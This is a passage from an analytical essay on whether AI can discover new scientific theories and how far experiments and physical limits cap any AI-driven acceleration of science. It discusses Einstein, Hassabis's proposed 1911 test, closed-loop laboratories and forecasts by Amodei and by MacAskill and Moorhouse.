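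Zahavy thinks that a current language model could plausibly have derived the equations of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, and might even have caught Einstein's 1913 mistake. But in his view, it could not have come up with the assumptions. He also rejects the reply that general relativity is itself a compression of what physicists knew. The finished theory is simple, but Einstein reached it through curved geometry, which at first made the theory more complicated. A system that looked for the shortest description at every step might instead have kept Newton's theory and added a planet.

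In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that people form theories by guessing explanations and criticising them, not by deriving them from data. Observations serve to eliminate bad guesses. A good explanation is hard to vary, because changing any part of it would stop it from accounting for the facts. The Greeks explained winter by the grief of the goddess Demeter, but another god with another motive would have explained it just as well. We now explain winter by the tilt of the Earth's axis, and we can't alter that without getting the seasons wrong somewhere. The tilt also implies that Australia has its winter when Greece has its summer, which no Greek had observed. If Deutsch is right, more data and more computing power will not produce explanations unless the AI system also has a way of guessing them.

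This objection is to the method, not to machines, since Deutsch holds that a computer could in principle do anything a human mind does, including creating explanations. Systems such as AlphaEvolve also follow the process he describes, in which a language model generates guesses and a verifier eliminates some of them. They differ from his ideal because the verifier usually selects guesses by their score, and an easily varied explanation can score as well as a good one.

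Zahavy's historical argument has two weaknesses. First, his own account shows that data did play a part. By the summer of 1915, Einstein knew that his 1913 theory failed to explain Mercury's orbit, which was one reason he gave it up. Second, physicists had a reason besides observation to doubt Newton's theory. Newton's gravity acts at a distance, whereas they had come to explain electricity and magnetism by fields that spread through space. Zahavy concedes that an AI could plausibly find such contradictions by searching the literature, but replies that resolving them is harder. That is true, but a system that can find contradictions is no longer limited to reducing prediction errors.

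The other weakness is the inference that because Einstein reached his idea in a certain way, it has to be reached that way. Zahavy traces the equivalence principle to physical sensations Einstein imagined, and proposes that AI needs simulated worlds in which it can act, for instance by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens. Such worlds may help, but Einstein's example can't show that there is no other way to reach the same idea, and all the facts about falling bodies that he used were already in print.

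### Deriving general relativity from the knowledge of 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an experiment to settle the matter, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. He suggested training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it succeeded, he would consider it artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

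The cut-off date matters because Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, so a model trained on the physics of 1911 could read about it. Such a model would still have to connect gravity with curved space, which would be a remarkable achievement. But it would start with the idea that Zahavy considers decisive, and much of the rest would be mathematics that he thinks a language model could already do. A test of whether a machine can make the jump to that idea on its own would need training data that stops before 1907.

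The attempts so far have been small. Shalyt and colleagues mention one by Michael Hla, who trained a family of models called GPT-1900 on text from before 1900. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a version that Hla rewarded for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect (light knocking electrons out of metal). That version scored 0.58 on the project's own physics evaluation, and a later one did better. The task is easier than Einstein's because the model is given the anomaly and only has to work out what is wrong. According to Zahavy, Einstein had hardly any anomaly to start from when he developed general relativity.

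Keeping later text out of the training data is also hard. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* notes that the project's standard base model was trained on some text from after 1900, so this version, with 3.29 billion parameters, starts from a cleaner one. *Introducing talkie* presents a model with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Talkie can't be used for Hassabis's test, because physicists had been writing about general relativity for 15 years by then. But Willison reports that its developers ask whether models of this kind could make discoveries from after their cut-off dates, and that they cite Hassabis's question as an example.

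Either result would be hard to interpret. If a model failed, this might be because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's leading models learn from. If it succeeded, we would have to rule out leaked data and hints in the instructions. Even telling a model that gravity needs a new theory would be a hint, because most physicists of 1911 did not believe that.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest using artificial worlds with invented laws, since no model can have read about those. The simulated systems of Ji and colleagues are a modest version of this, but their agents received a modelling language that could express every right answer. Newton's followers could not have written the right answer about gravity in the language they used, because it had no way to say that space is curved. A harder test would leave out a concept that the correct theory needs, so that the agent would have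 to invent it. If AI passed such tests and still produced no new physics, Shalyt and colleagues think the obstacle might be physics itself, because the remaining theories might be too complicated to find or impossible to test.

### Evidence that machines do understand some things

One reply to the critics is that understanding consists in what a system can do. If a system explained new phenomena, applied theories to new cases and unified known facts, it would be odd to insist that it understood none of them. All three accounts allow this. But ordinary test scores do not measure these abilities well. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults a model that scored 95% on a benchmark of diagnoses. She can't tell from the score whether to trust the model about her unusual patient. She could look up how the model did on similar cases, but she would already need to know what disease the patient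 has to know which cases are similar.

Researchers can sometimes answer the doctor's question by looking inside the model. In one study that Queloz and Beckmann describe, Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, pain in the upper right abdomen and slightly abnormal liver tests. When prompted for the next symptom to ask about, it named visual disturbances. The researchers found that the listed symptoms had activated an internal representation of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated representations of the disease's other symptoms. When they suppressed the representation of pre-eclampsia, the model named loss of appetite instead, which fit the model's second candidate diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts.

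The model inferred a hidden cause that would explain the observations, and then what else that cause would produce. This is abduction in Peirce's sense, so language models do not lack abduction altogether. But pre-eclampsia was already in the textbooks, just as planets were familiar when astronomers proposed Vulcan. Choosing the best explanation from known kinds is easier than devising a new kind, and only devising a new kind would fill the empty cell in Shalyt and colleagues' table.

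There is also evidence that neural networks compress what they learn. In an early experiment, a small network was trained to add numbers on a scale that starts again after reaching a maximum, as a clock does. At first it seemed only to memorise its examples, but after more training it could solve problems it had never seen. It had replaced its memorised answers with a general procedure that treats numbers as angles on circles. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, uses the same 28 neurons to add plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours. To find the month that comes eight months after June, it turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February.

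Freeborn concludes that networks can and often do understand. By his criteria, a system understands a property of the world if it contains a model that tracks the property without memorising it, stable rules connect that model to the world, and the system can derive predictions from the model. In a network, these rules are the fixed ways it turns measurements into input numbers and output numbers into forecasts. He deliberately requires less than many philosophers would. He leaves out causes, and he draws his examples from well-defined systems such as geometry, algebra and games.

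Even so, he calls this understanding "fractured" because he finds that it usually falls short of the scientific ideal. A network's internal variables rarely match the natural variables of the system it models. The network doesn't derive its regularities from deeper ones, and it tends to combine many local rules instead of using a few general principles. The orbit model of Vafa and colleagues fits this description, since it predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly but had no consistent law of force. Queloz and Beckmann dislike the word "fractured" because a model with several overlapping mechanisms can be more robust than a model with only one. They may be right about everyday reliability, but in fundamental physics, physicists are trying to replace patchworks of local rules.

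Defenders can also point out that human scientists often had the wrong picture. James Clerk Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism by imagining space full of tiny spinning vortices. Physicists later dropped the vortices and kept the equations. For centuries, scholars accurately described how light bends in glass and water while believing false things about vision. Leslie, writing about Zahavy's paper, adds that Michael Faraday looked for a connection between the forces of nature partly because he believed one God had made them all.

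These cases show that a theory can be a great advance even if its author misunderstood why it works. By the same standard, we should judge AI by what it produces, not how it produces it. But the wrong pictures helped these scientists do something that a bare predictor cannot. Maxwell's vortices gave him parts that he could rearrange, and Faraday's faith gave him a reason to continue when experiments failed. So these examples also support the critics, because they suggest that discovery requires some picture, even a false one.

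Recent mathematics is the best evidence that AI can have new ideas. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. It used tools from algebraic number theory that, according to *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026), nobody had thought to apply. A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture followed later that year, using a code that surprised a specialist in the field. Zahavy himself says that the ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a hidden rule from a few examples, require an abductive leap. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on the second version of those puzzles, according to ARC Prize, which runs them.

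These results make it hard to argue that language models can only rearrange what they have read, but the cell for physics is still empty. A mathematician who invents a strange object can prove that it does what is required, whereas a physicist who proposes a new principle has to test whether it holds in the world. Zahavy limits his argument to the physical sciences for a similar reason. The main argument that AI cannot make such a discovery is now that it hasn't yet, which is a weak basis for predictions given how quickly mathematics changed in 2026.

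### Where a lack of understanding would matter

The argument for an intelligence explosion may not require machines to understand much. AI research rewards results more than explanations, and developers routinely adopt changes that improve a model before anyone knows why they work. Shalyt and colleagues cite what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that methods using huge amounts of computing and data often beat methods built on human theories. So AI could keep improving itself for a long time by trial and error.

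A system does not need to understand a subject to surpass people in it. King notes that the database of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, covers more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold does not provide a law of protein folding, and there may be no simple law to find. Physicists have often found compact laws because events at one scale hardly depend on the details at another. Where scales cannot be separated, as in much of chemistry and biology, Shalyt and colleagues accept that accurate prediction may be the best anyone can hope for. A system can also be dangerous without understanding. An agent that finds and exploits a software flaw does the same damage whether or not it understands why the flaw exists.

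A lack of understanding would matter more in choosing questions. In *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026) use Herbert Simon's distinction between well-structured problems, which have a clear goal and a test of success, and ill-structured ones, where someone must first work out what the problem is. They think language models are increasingly good at well-structured problems, but that breakthroughs tend to start from ill-structured ones. They also argue that understanding how galaxies evolve takes more than recovering Newton's equations. Astronomers know the forces involved and can simulate them well, but they also want to understand how such complex systems behave as a whole and which histories produced the galaxies we see. They can't work out from the equations alone which of those histories to investigate.

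A machine might make up for choosing questions poorly by pursuing every question at once. The objection, which Peirce saw, is that there are a great many hypotheses, and testing each one takes so much time, energy and money that economy has to come before every other consideration. Cheap AI labour weakens this objection for questions that a computer can answer, but much less for those that need a telescope or a clinical trial.

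Understanding also helps scientists notice that a theory is wrong. In 1998, two teams of astronomers trying to measure how quickly the expansion of the universe was slowing down found that it was speeding up. As Cruz-Martinez and colleagues recount, they had to consider dust, calibration errors and biased samples before anyone accepted the result. The same caution would have helped in 2014, when another team announced signs of gravitational waves from the early universe that turned out to come from dust in our own galaxy. A program that adjusts itself to fit the data might have treated the acceleration as a correction, without revealing a problem with the theory. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues expect AI to be useful for generating and testing alternative models, which people rarely have time to do. But a system that can suggest a hundred reasons why an observation looks strange can make each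 one sound plausible, and someone still has to work out which is right.

The third difficulty comes when conditions change. Before Einstein, Hendrik Lorentz had worked out how measurements of space and time differ for moving observers, to accommodate the results of experiments with electricity and light. Einstein derived the same equations from simple principles, notably that the speed of light is the same for everyone. No experiment at the time could favour one version over the other, and a program that scored theories by their fit would have rated them equally. Yet physicists could use Einstein's principles to predict results far outside the experiments that Lorentz had tried to explain, and those principles led to general relativity. Cruz-Martinez and colleagues use this example to argue that there is no clear measure of scientific discovery. Without such a measure, it is also unclear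 what to train an AI to do.

Premise 5 makes two claims. The first, that processing data and producing formulas is enough, looks true for much of applied science and false for the search for new fundamental theories. The second, that the gap will close, is harder to assess. Language models already make simple abductive inferences and sometimes form compact internal models, and these abilities seem to be improving. But nobody has a reliable way to reward a model for finding the principle instead of the equation. Much depends on how easily a system can test its ideas, because a system that can check its predictions in every new situation has less need for an explanation of why they hold.

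### What people may stop understanding

Even if machines come to understand nature very well, people may not. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may produce more but understand less, without noticing that they do. Researchers may think they understand a phenomenon because their tool predicts it. They may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those AI can test. They may also treat a tool as neutral although it reflects the data and people that shaped it.

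Jeannot compares the future of science to chess, where the best programs beat every human and even grandmasters cannot always explain their moves. Players trust the moves because the programs win. If AI systems start to produce theories in the same way, scientists could have excellent predictions but no theory that a person can argue about, extend to a new field or recognise as broken. Ting and colleagues treat understanding as something a community shares, so a discovery is complete only when others can reconstruct it in their own minds. By that standard, a theory that predicts well but that no person can follow does not yet count as human understanding. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems will explain such theories to one another in a mathematics that people can't learn, and that waiting for people to catch up would only slow the work.

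Mathematics in 2026 offers examples of both outcomes. Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was opaque at first, but within weeks mathematicians had worked out the geometry behind it and found infinitely many others. The Riemann hypothesis is a harder case because, although mathematicians know the outline of the argument, nobody has read the proof's 17 million lines of code. For most of the details, they are like Wei's child, who knows what caused the fire because a reliable source said so. A proof checker is a far more reliable source than most adults, but its output doesn't explain why a theorem is true.

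Using an opaque tool doesn't always mean losing understanding. Ting and colleagues recall that twenty years ago some astronomers dismissed computer simulations as not real theory. Astronomers now use them to connect theories with phenomena too complicated to calculate by hand, and have learned when to trust them. They may also learn when to trust AI, but that requires people who know the subject well enough to notice when a tool is wrong, and Jeannot fears there will be fewer of them. If an AI can do in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, a university has a reason to buy computing instead of training students. Jimenez and colleagues cite economic research on a similar "knowledge collapse", in which people stop acquiring expertise because AI has made it less worthwhile.

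None of this counts against premise 5. It could even make the argument's conclusion easier to reach, since machines will surpass human scientists sooner if human scientists are getting worse. It also makes mistakes harder to catch. Shalyt and colleagues point out that a model that predicts without explaining is harder to supervise, disprove and trust. Experts do this checking, and an expert who retires without training a successor can't be replaced in a few months.

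## Experiments and the limits set by the physical world

Premise 6 is that experiments and nature do not cap the pace of science. A computer can check a formal proof as soon as an AI system has written it, but to find out whether a new drug works, researchers have to wait for cells to grow, and later for patients to get better or worse.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, criticized this idea in *Thinkism*, a 2008 essay on his blog, The Technium. "Thinkism" was his name for the belief that we can solve any problem by thinking about it well enough. He imagined a smarter-than-human AI appearing in 2045 and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He argued that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because nobody has done all the necessary experiments, and experiments on living things take "calendar time". Similarly, he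 argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly (2017) later wrote that "intelligences are only one factor in progress."

Kelly expected AI to speed up science, but he ruled out instant discoveries, even within a year of such an AI's arrival. Machines could still surpass human scientists over several years, so we need to know how much of a scientific project consists of waiting.

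### One drug from hypothesis to approval

Suppose a biologist suspects that blocking a certain protein would slow a cancer's growth. Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, writes in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that experiments on cells can take days or weeks, experiments on animals take months, and experiments on people often take years. The table gives invented figures for an imaginary project. The third column shows the time that would remain if thinking, planning and paperwork took no time.

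| Step | Months today | Months that thinking cannot shorten | What the project waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the hypothesis | 12 | 0 | nothing physical |
| Test it in cells | 12 | 2 | cells to grow |
| Design and make a drug | 24 | 3 | materials, equipment and chemical reactions |
| Test the drug in animals | 12 | 5 | tumours to grow and side effects to appear |
| Test it in patients | 48 | 22 | patients to enrol and respond |
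| Get approval | 12 | 4 | the regulator |
| Total | 120 | 36 | |

Faster thinking cannot shorten 30% of this project. By Amdahl's formula, unlimited thinking speed would make the project at most 3.3 times as fast (1/0.3), so the drug would arrive after three years instead of ten. Doing the other seven years of work ten times as fast would achieve most of that gain, cutting the project to 3.7 years.

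Real projects may have less to gain from faster thinking. MIT Technology Review's *Closing the data loop in AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) puts the average time to bring a drug to market at 10 to 15 years and the failure rate at more than 90%. If waiting took up half of a project's time, faster thinking could at most double the project's speed.

In January 2020, Moderna settled on the sequence of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved those two days, but manufacturing, trials and review took another eleven months. In the main trial, half of about 30,000 volunteers received a placebo, and the researchers could compare the two groups only after enough volunteers had caught the virus.

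But eleven months is very fast for a vaccine, and Amodei thinks approval could have come much sooner. He argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to distinguish its benefit from chance. In a simple trial, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. A more intelligent designer could therefore shorten trials by inventing better drugs, but ruling out harm that takes five years to appear would still require following patients for five years.

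### More experiments, better experiments and simulations

A company can also run many slow projects at once. Suppose each candidate drug takes three years to test and has a 10% chance of success. A company that tests candidates one after another needs ten attempts on average, or 30 years. A company that tests 22 at once has a 90% chance of at least one success within three years, but it needs 22 times as many laboratories and patients at the same time. The calculation also assumes that the candidates fail for unrelated reasons. If they all rely on the same mistaken idea about the disease, they will all fail.

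Choosing experiments well can save even more time. Suppose one gene out of 1,000 causes some effect, and each experiment takes a week. Switching off one gene at a time would take about 500 weeks on average, or nearly ten years. If the experimenter can switch off any group of genes and see whether the effect disappears, each experiment can rule out half of the remaining genes, and ten weeks are enough. No intelligence could guarantee an answer in nine weeks, because nine yes-or-no results can distinguish only 512 possibilities. Real cells die if they lose too many genes, so the saving would be smaller. A laboratory with enough robots could test all 1,000 genes separately in the first week, so choosing experiments well matters most when a laboratory can run only a few.

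There is some evidence that AI can make such choices. Owkin's *Towards AI Scientists that learn from the lab* (2026) describes agents that looked for the genes behind changes in cells and received experimental results after each round. They found 166% to 185% more of the relevant genes than random selection did. This is the company's own result, and it doesn't show whether the agents choose better than an experienced biologist, because random selection is easy to beat.

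Simulation could replace some experiments, for instance by screening thousands of drugs on a model of a cell so that laboratories test only the best. Zitnik Lab (2026), a group at Harvard, published a paper in *Cell* in September on "biomedical world models", which simulate how living systems change when someone intervenes in them. Amodei hopes that better simulations and better animal and cell models will reduce the number of attempts that clinical trials require, especially for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear. Kelly had already objected in the 2008 essay that researchers have to test a simulation against real cells, which grow no faster than before. But they only have to do this once for each kind of prediction, and can then reuse the model as long as new drugs stay within the conditions they tested.

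### What closed-loop laboratories had achieved by 2026

In a closed-loop laboratory, a machine uses the results of one set of experiments to choose the next. King helped build an early one, a robot called Adam that studied yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. A second robot, Eve, screened compounds for drug discovery and focused on searching efficiently.

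*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) describes a newer system, Genesis, which is meant to control 1,000 tiny bioreactors and run 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day. Earlier work had added 92 genes to a model of how yeast switches from one food to another, an increase of 45%. If Genesis reaches its target, each bioreactor will complete about one cycle a day. Genesis could then investigate a thousand separate questions at once, but ten experiments that each depend on the previous one would still take about ten days.

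Agents based on language models have also begun to direct laboratory work. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), agents searched over several rounds for aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen molecule. Tests against other molecules showed that many of the candidates also bound to the wrong targets. The agents traced the problem to particular patterns in the raw sequencing data and switched to strands with different structures, which were selective again. This is encouraging because the agents that Salvaggio described had kept going when an approach had obviously failed. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that revises more of its work. GALILEO, which searches for therapeutic peptides (short chains of the building blocks of proteins), uses laboratory results to change its designs, its choice of tests and its hypotheses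 about how a peptide works.

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, August 2026), a review, is more cautious about the field as a whole. It reports that laboratories have confirmed findings by several AI systems, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". Generating huge numbers of candidates worked in mathematics because checking one costs almost nothing. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and often settles only part of the question, so AI systems will have to learn from sparse and noisy results over days or months. In the future the review describes, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue.

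These systems show that agents can run the loop on some problems. To learn how much time they save, we would need to give a good human team the same problem, laboratory and budget.

### A century of progress in a decade

Amodei agrees with Kelly about most of the obstacles. He lists five things that limit the returns to intelligence: the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics. He still predicts that AI will achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years, counting from when there are millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields.

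Amodei's main reason is that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, often new tools for measuring or altering living things. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make several such discoveries, which suggests to him that talent matters more than lengthy experiments. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many researchers could pursue them at once.

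King gives an example that supports Amodei against Kelly. In 1986, Don Swanson combined separate groups of papers on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and proposed a previously unpublished link between fish oil and the syndrome. The evidence was already in print, but nobody had read all of it together. An AI that can read everything might find many more such links, though it would still need trials to confirm them.

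Hindsight makes Amodei's case look stronger than it is. CRISPR seems an obvious opportunity now, but in 1990 it was one of many curiosities in bacteria, most of which never led to anything. Scientists who make several major discoveries may also owe some of them to the money and equipment the first one brought.

The forecast also depends heavily on parallel work. No amount of intelligence could make the imaginary drug project even four times as fast, so a tenfold pace would require running more projects at once. This is plausible for laboratory tools that researchers can test in cells, but a decade leaves time for only about three rounds of drug trials if each builds on the last. Amodei accepts that some delays are unavoidable, so he doubts that AI could fit a century of biology into a single year.

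In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a broader forecast that AI will probably produce a century of progress across all of technology in a decade. In their model, this requires total research effort to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. In their conservative scenario, AI's research effort grows fivefold a year once it has caught up with that of humans, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

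To allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they assume that a century of progress takes 10,000-fold growth in thinking, ten times their rounded estimate of 1,000-fold. This is the weakest step in their argument, because they assume that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, as chips and labour may be in AI research, progress has a limit that even a ten-million-fold increase in thinking would not raise.

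MacAskill and Moorhouse have three better replies. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to designing the best ones and analysing the results. Companies would also have strong reasons to build more laboratories, with people doing the manual work at first and robots doing it later. Finally, a century of progress is an average over all fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could produce it even if medicine made no progress. This makes the forecast easier to fulfil, but it also makes it less impressive, because people who hope for a century of progress mostly want cures.

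### The case that AI could slow science

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether AI will speed up science much. They have suggested that even human-level AI may turn out to be a "normal technology". *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) summarises this as the view that such AI would have profound effects, but no greater than those of the internet or smartphones, and that society would have time to adapt. Firms, hospitals and governments take years to change how they work, even when a new tool is ready.

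*Could AI slow science?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025) describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of scientific papers has grown exponentially but progress has not kept up. AI makes papers easier to write without necessarily making breakthroughs more likely, so it could widen the gap. It also lets researchers use methods they don't understand, and their errors then enter the literature.

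A study by James Evans and co-authors fits this worry. *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* reports that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and win promotion sooner, while AI-assisted research concentrates on a smaller set of questions. These are correlations, and ambitious scientists may be quicker to adopt AI. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* compares forecasts like Amodei's with the productivity paradox, the long delay before the benefits of computers showed up in productivity statistics.

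This evidence comes from people who use AI as a tool in existing institutions and whose careers depend on publishing. It is weaker evidence about AI systems that do the research themselves, which is what Amodei has in mind. But even after a discovery is made, human institutions and the physical world still limit how soon it helps anyone. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to one person at a time. So physical limits may slow protection more than they slow threats.

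### What no mind could predict

A ten-year trial delays progress but eventually ends. Other limits would cap what a mind could achieve however long it had to think. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos theory to argue that some of these limits are surprisingly low. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small uncertainties grow exponentially. Beyond about ten days, detailed simulations predict the weather less well than a guess based on the historical climate of the same place.

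Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day and, with current instruments, makes the forecast useless after ten days, when it has grown about 1,000-fold. Instruments 1,000 times as precise would extend the forecast to 20 days, and instruments a million times as precise to only 30. Precision also has a limit, because quantum mechanics leaves some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, which chaos can amplify until it affects things we can see. More intelligence would help find better models, but it could not recover information that nobody can measure.

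Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable too. They acknowledge that this is unsettled, because single neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others.

A system can be unpredictable in detail but predictable on average. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given day next year, but we know July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson note that a superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed, although in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably. Many goals also don't require a forecast. An engineer can design a bridge to withstand any likely storm without knowing when the next one will come.

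Missing data is another limit. Amodei observes that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them, and he doubts that a superintelligence would do drastically better, except by helping to build a bigger accelerator sooner. Unlike the limit set by chaos, this one can be temporary, because someone may collect the data later. It is permanent if the evidence no longer exists, as with a conversation from ten thousand years ago that left no trace.

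### How much room there is above human ability

These limits don't imply that human scientists are close to the best possible. Heninger and Johnson accept that a superintelligence could far outperform people at many tasks. Genewein and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, especially if we count large groups of AI systems. Unlike human brains, AI systems can run faster with more computing power, be given more memory, be copied along with everything they have learned, and share what one copy learns with all the others.

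Genewein and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They still call such a system "neither omniscient nor omnipotent". It could not send signals faster than light, compute without energy, or speed up a process that runs in real time and is too complex to simulate. But they add that we can rarely tell from such limits whether a particular goal, such as curing ageing, is achievable.

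MacAskill and Moorhouse give a further reason to expect that scientific ability can go far beyond the human level. Human brains evolved for survival and have only recently been used for science. In some fields, the best researchers are hundreds of times as productive as their peers, even though their brains and years of education differ only modestly. Some of that gap probably reflects funding, colleagues and luck. Even so, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best scientists alive today were already close to the limit of scientific ability.

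Genewein and colleagues also describe a way slow experiments could limit AI's intelligence. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, has proposed that systems trained mainly on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. If so, an AI would have to develop such concepts from raw observations and test them against the physical world, and its intelligence might then grow only as fast as experimental science. Lerchner's hypothesis is disputed, and Genewein and colleagues add that large groups of AI systems might surpass people anyway.

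### Which sciences would move first

The sciences that depend least on the physical world would speed up most. MacAskill and Moorhouse name mathematics, computer science and computational biology among the fastest, and drug development and high-energy physics among the slowest. The table orders some fields roughly by how long a typical test takes.

| Field | What a test waits for |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | a proof checker |
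| Computer science, including AI research | computing power |
| Psychology | volunteers, often online |
| Chemistry and materials science | equipment that makes and measures samples |
| Cell biology | cells, for days or weeks |
| Drug development | patients, often for years |
| High-energy physics | new accelerators |

Psychology is near the top because researchers can run many psychological experiments online. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes a system that designs an experiment, collects data on people's behaviour, compares theories and revises them before starting again. None of these steps needs a physical laboratory. However, a study that follows children's development over ten years would still take that long.

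Chemistry and materials science already have laboratories that plan and run their own experiments. Biology lags behind because, according to the aptamer paper, making biological molecules and testing whether they work are still slow and expensive.

A field can also move quickly in one respect and slowly in another. Jimenez and colleagues expect AI to transform particle physics through data analysis and simulation, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse expect comparatively slow progress because new experiments are expensive. Both could be right, because an AI could search decades of recorded collisions for patterns that people have missed, but if a theory predicts a particle too heavy for any existing accelerator to produce, physicists will have to build a larger one to find it.
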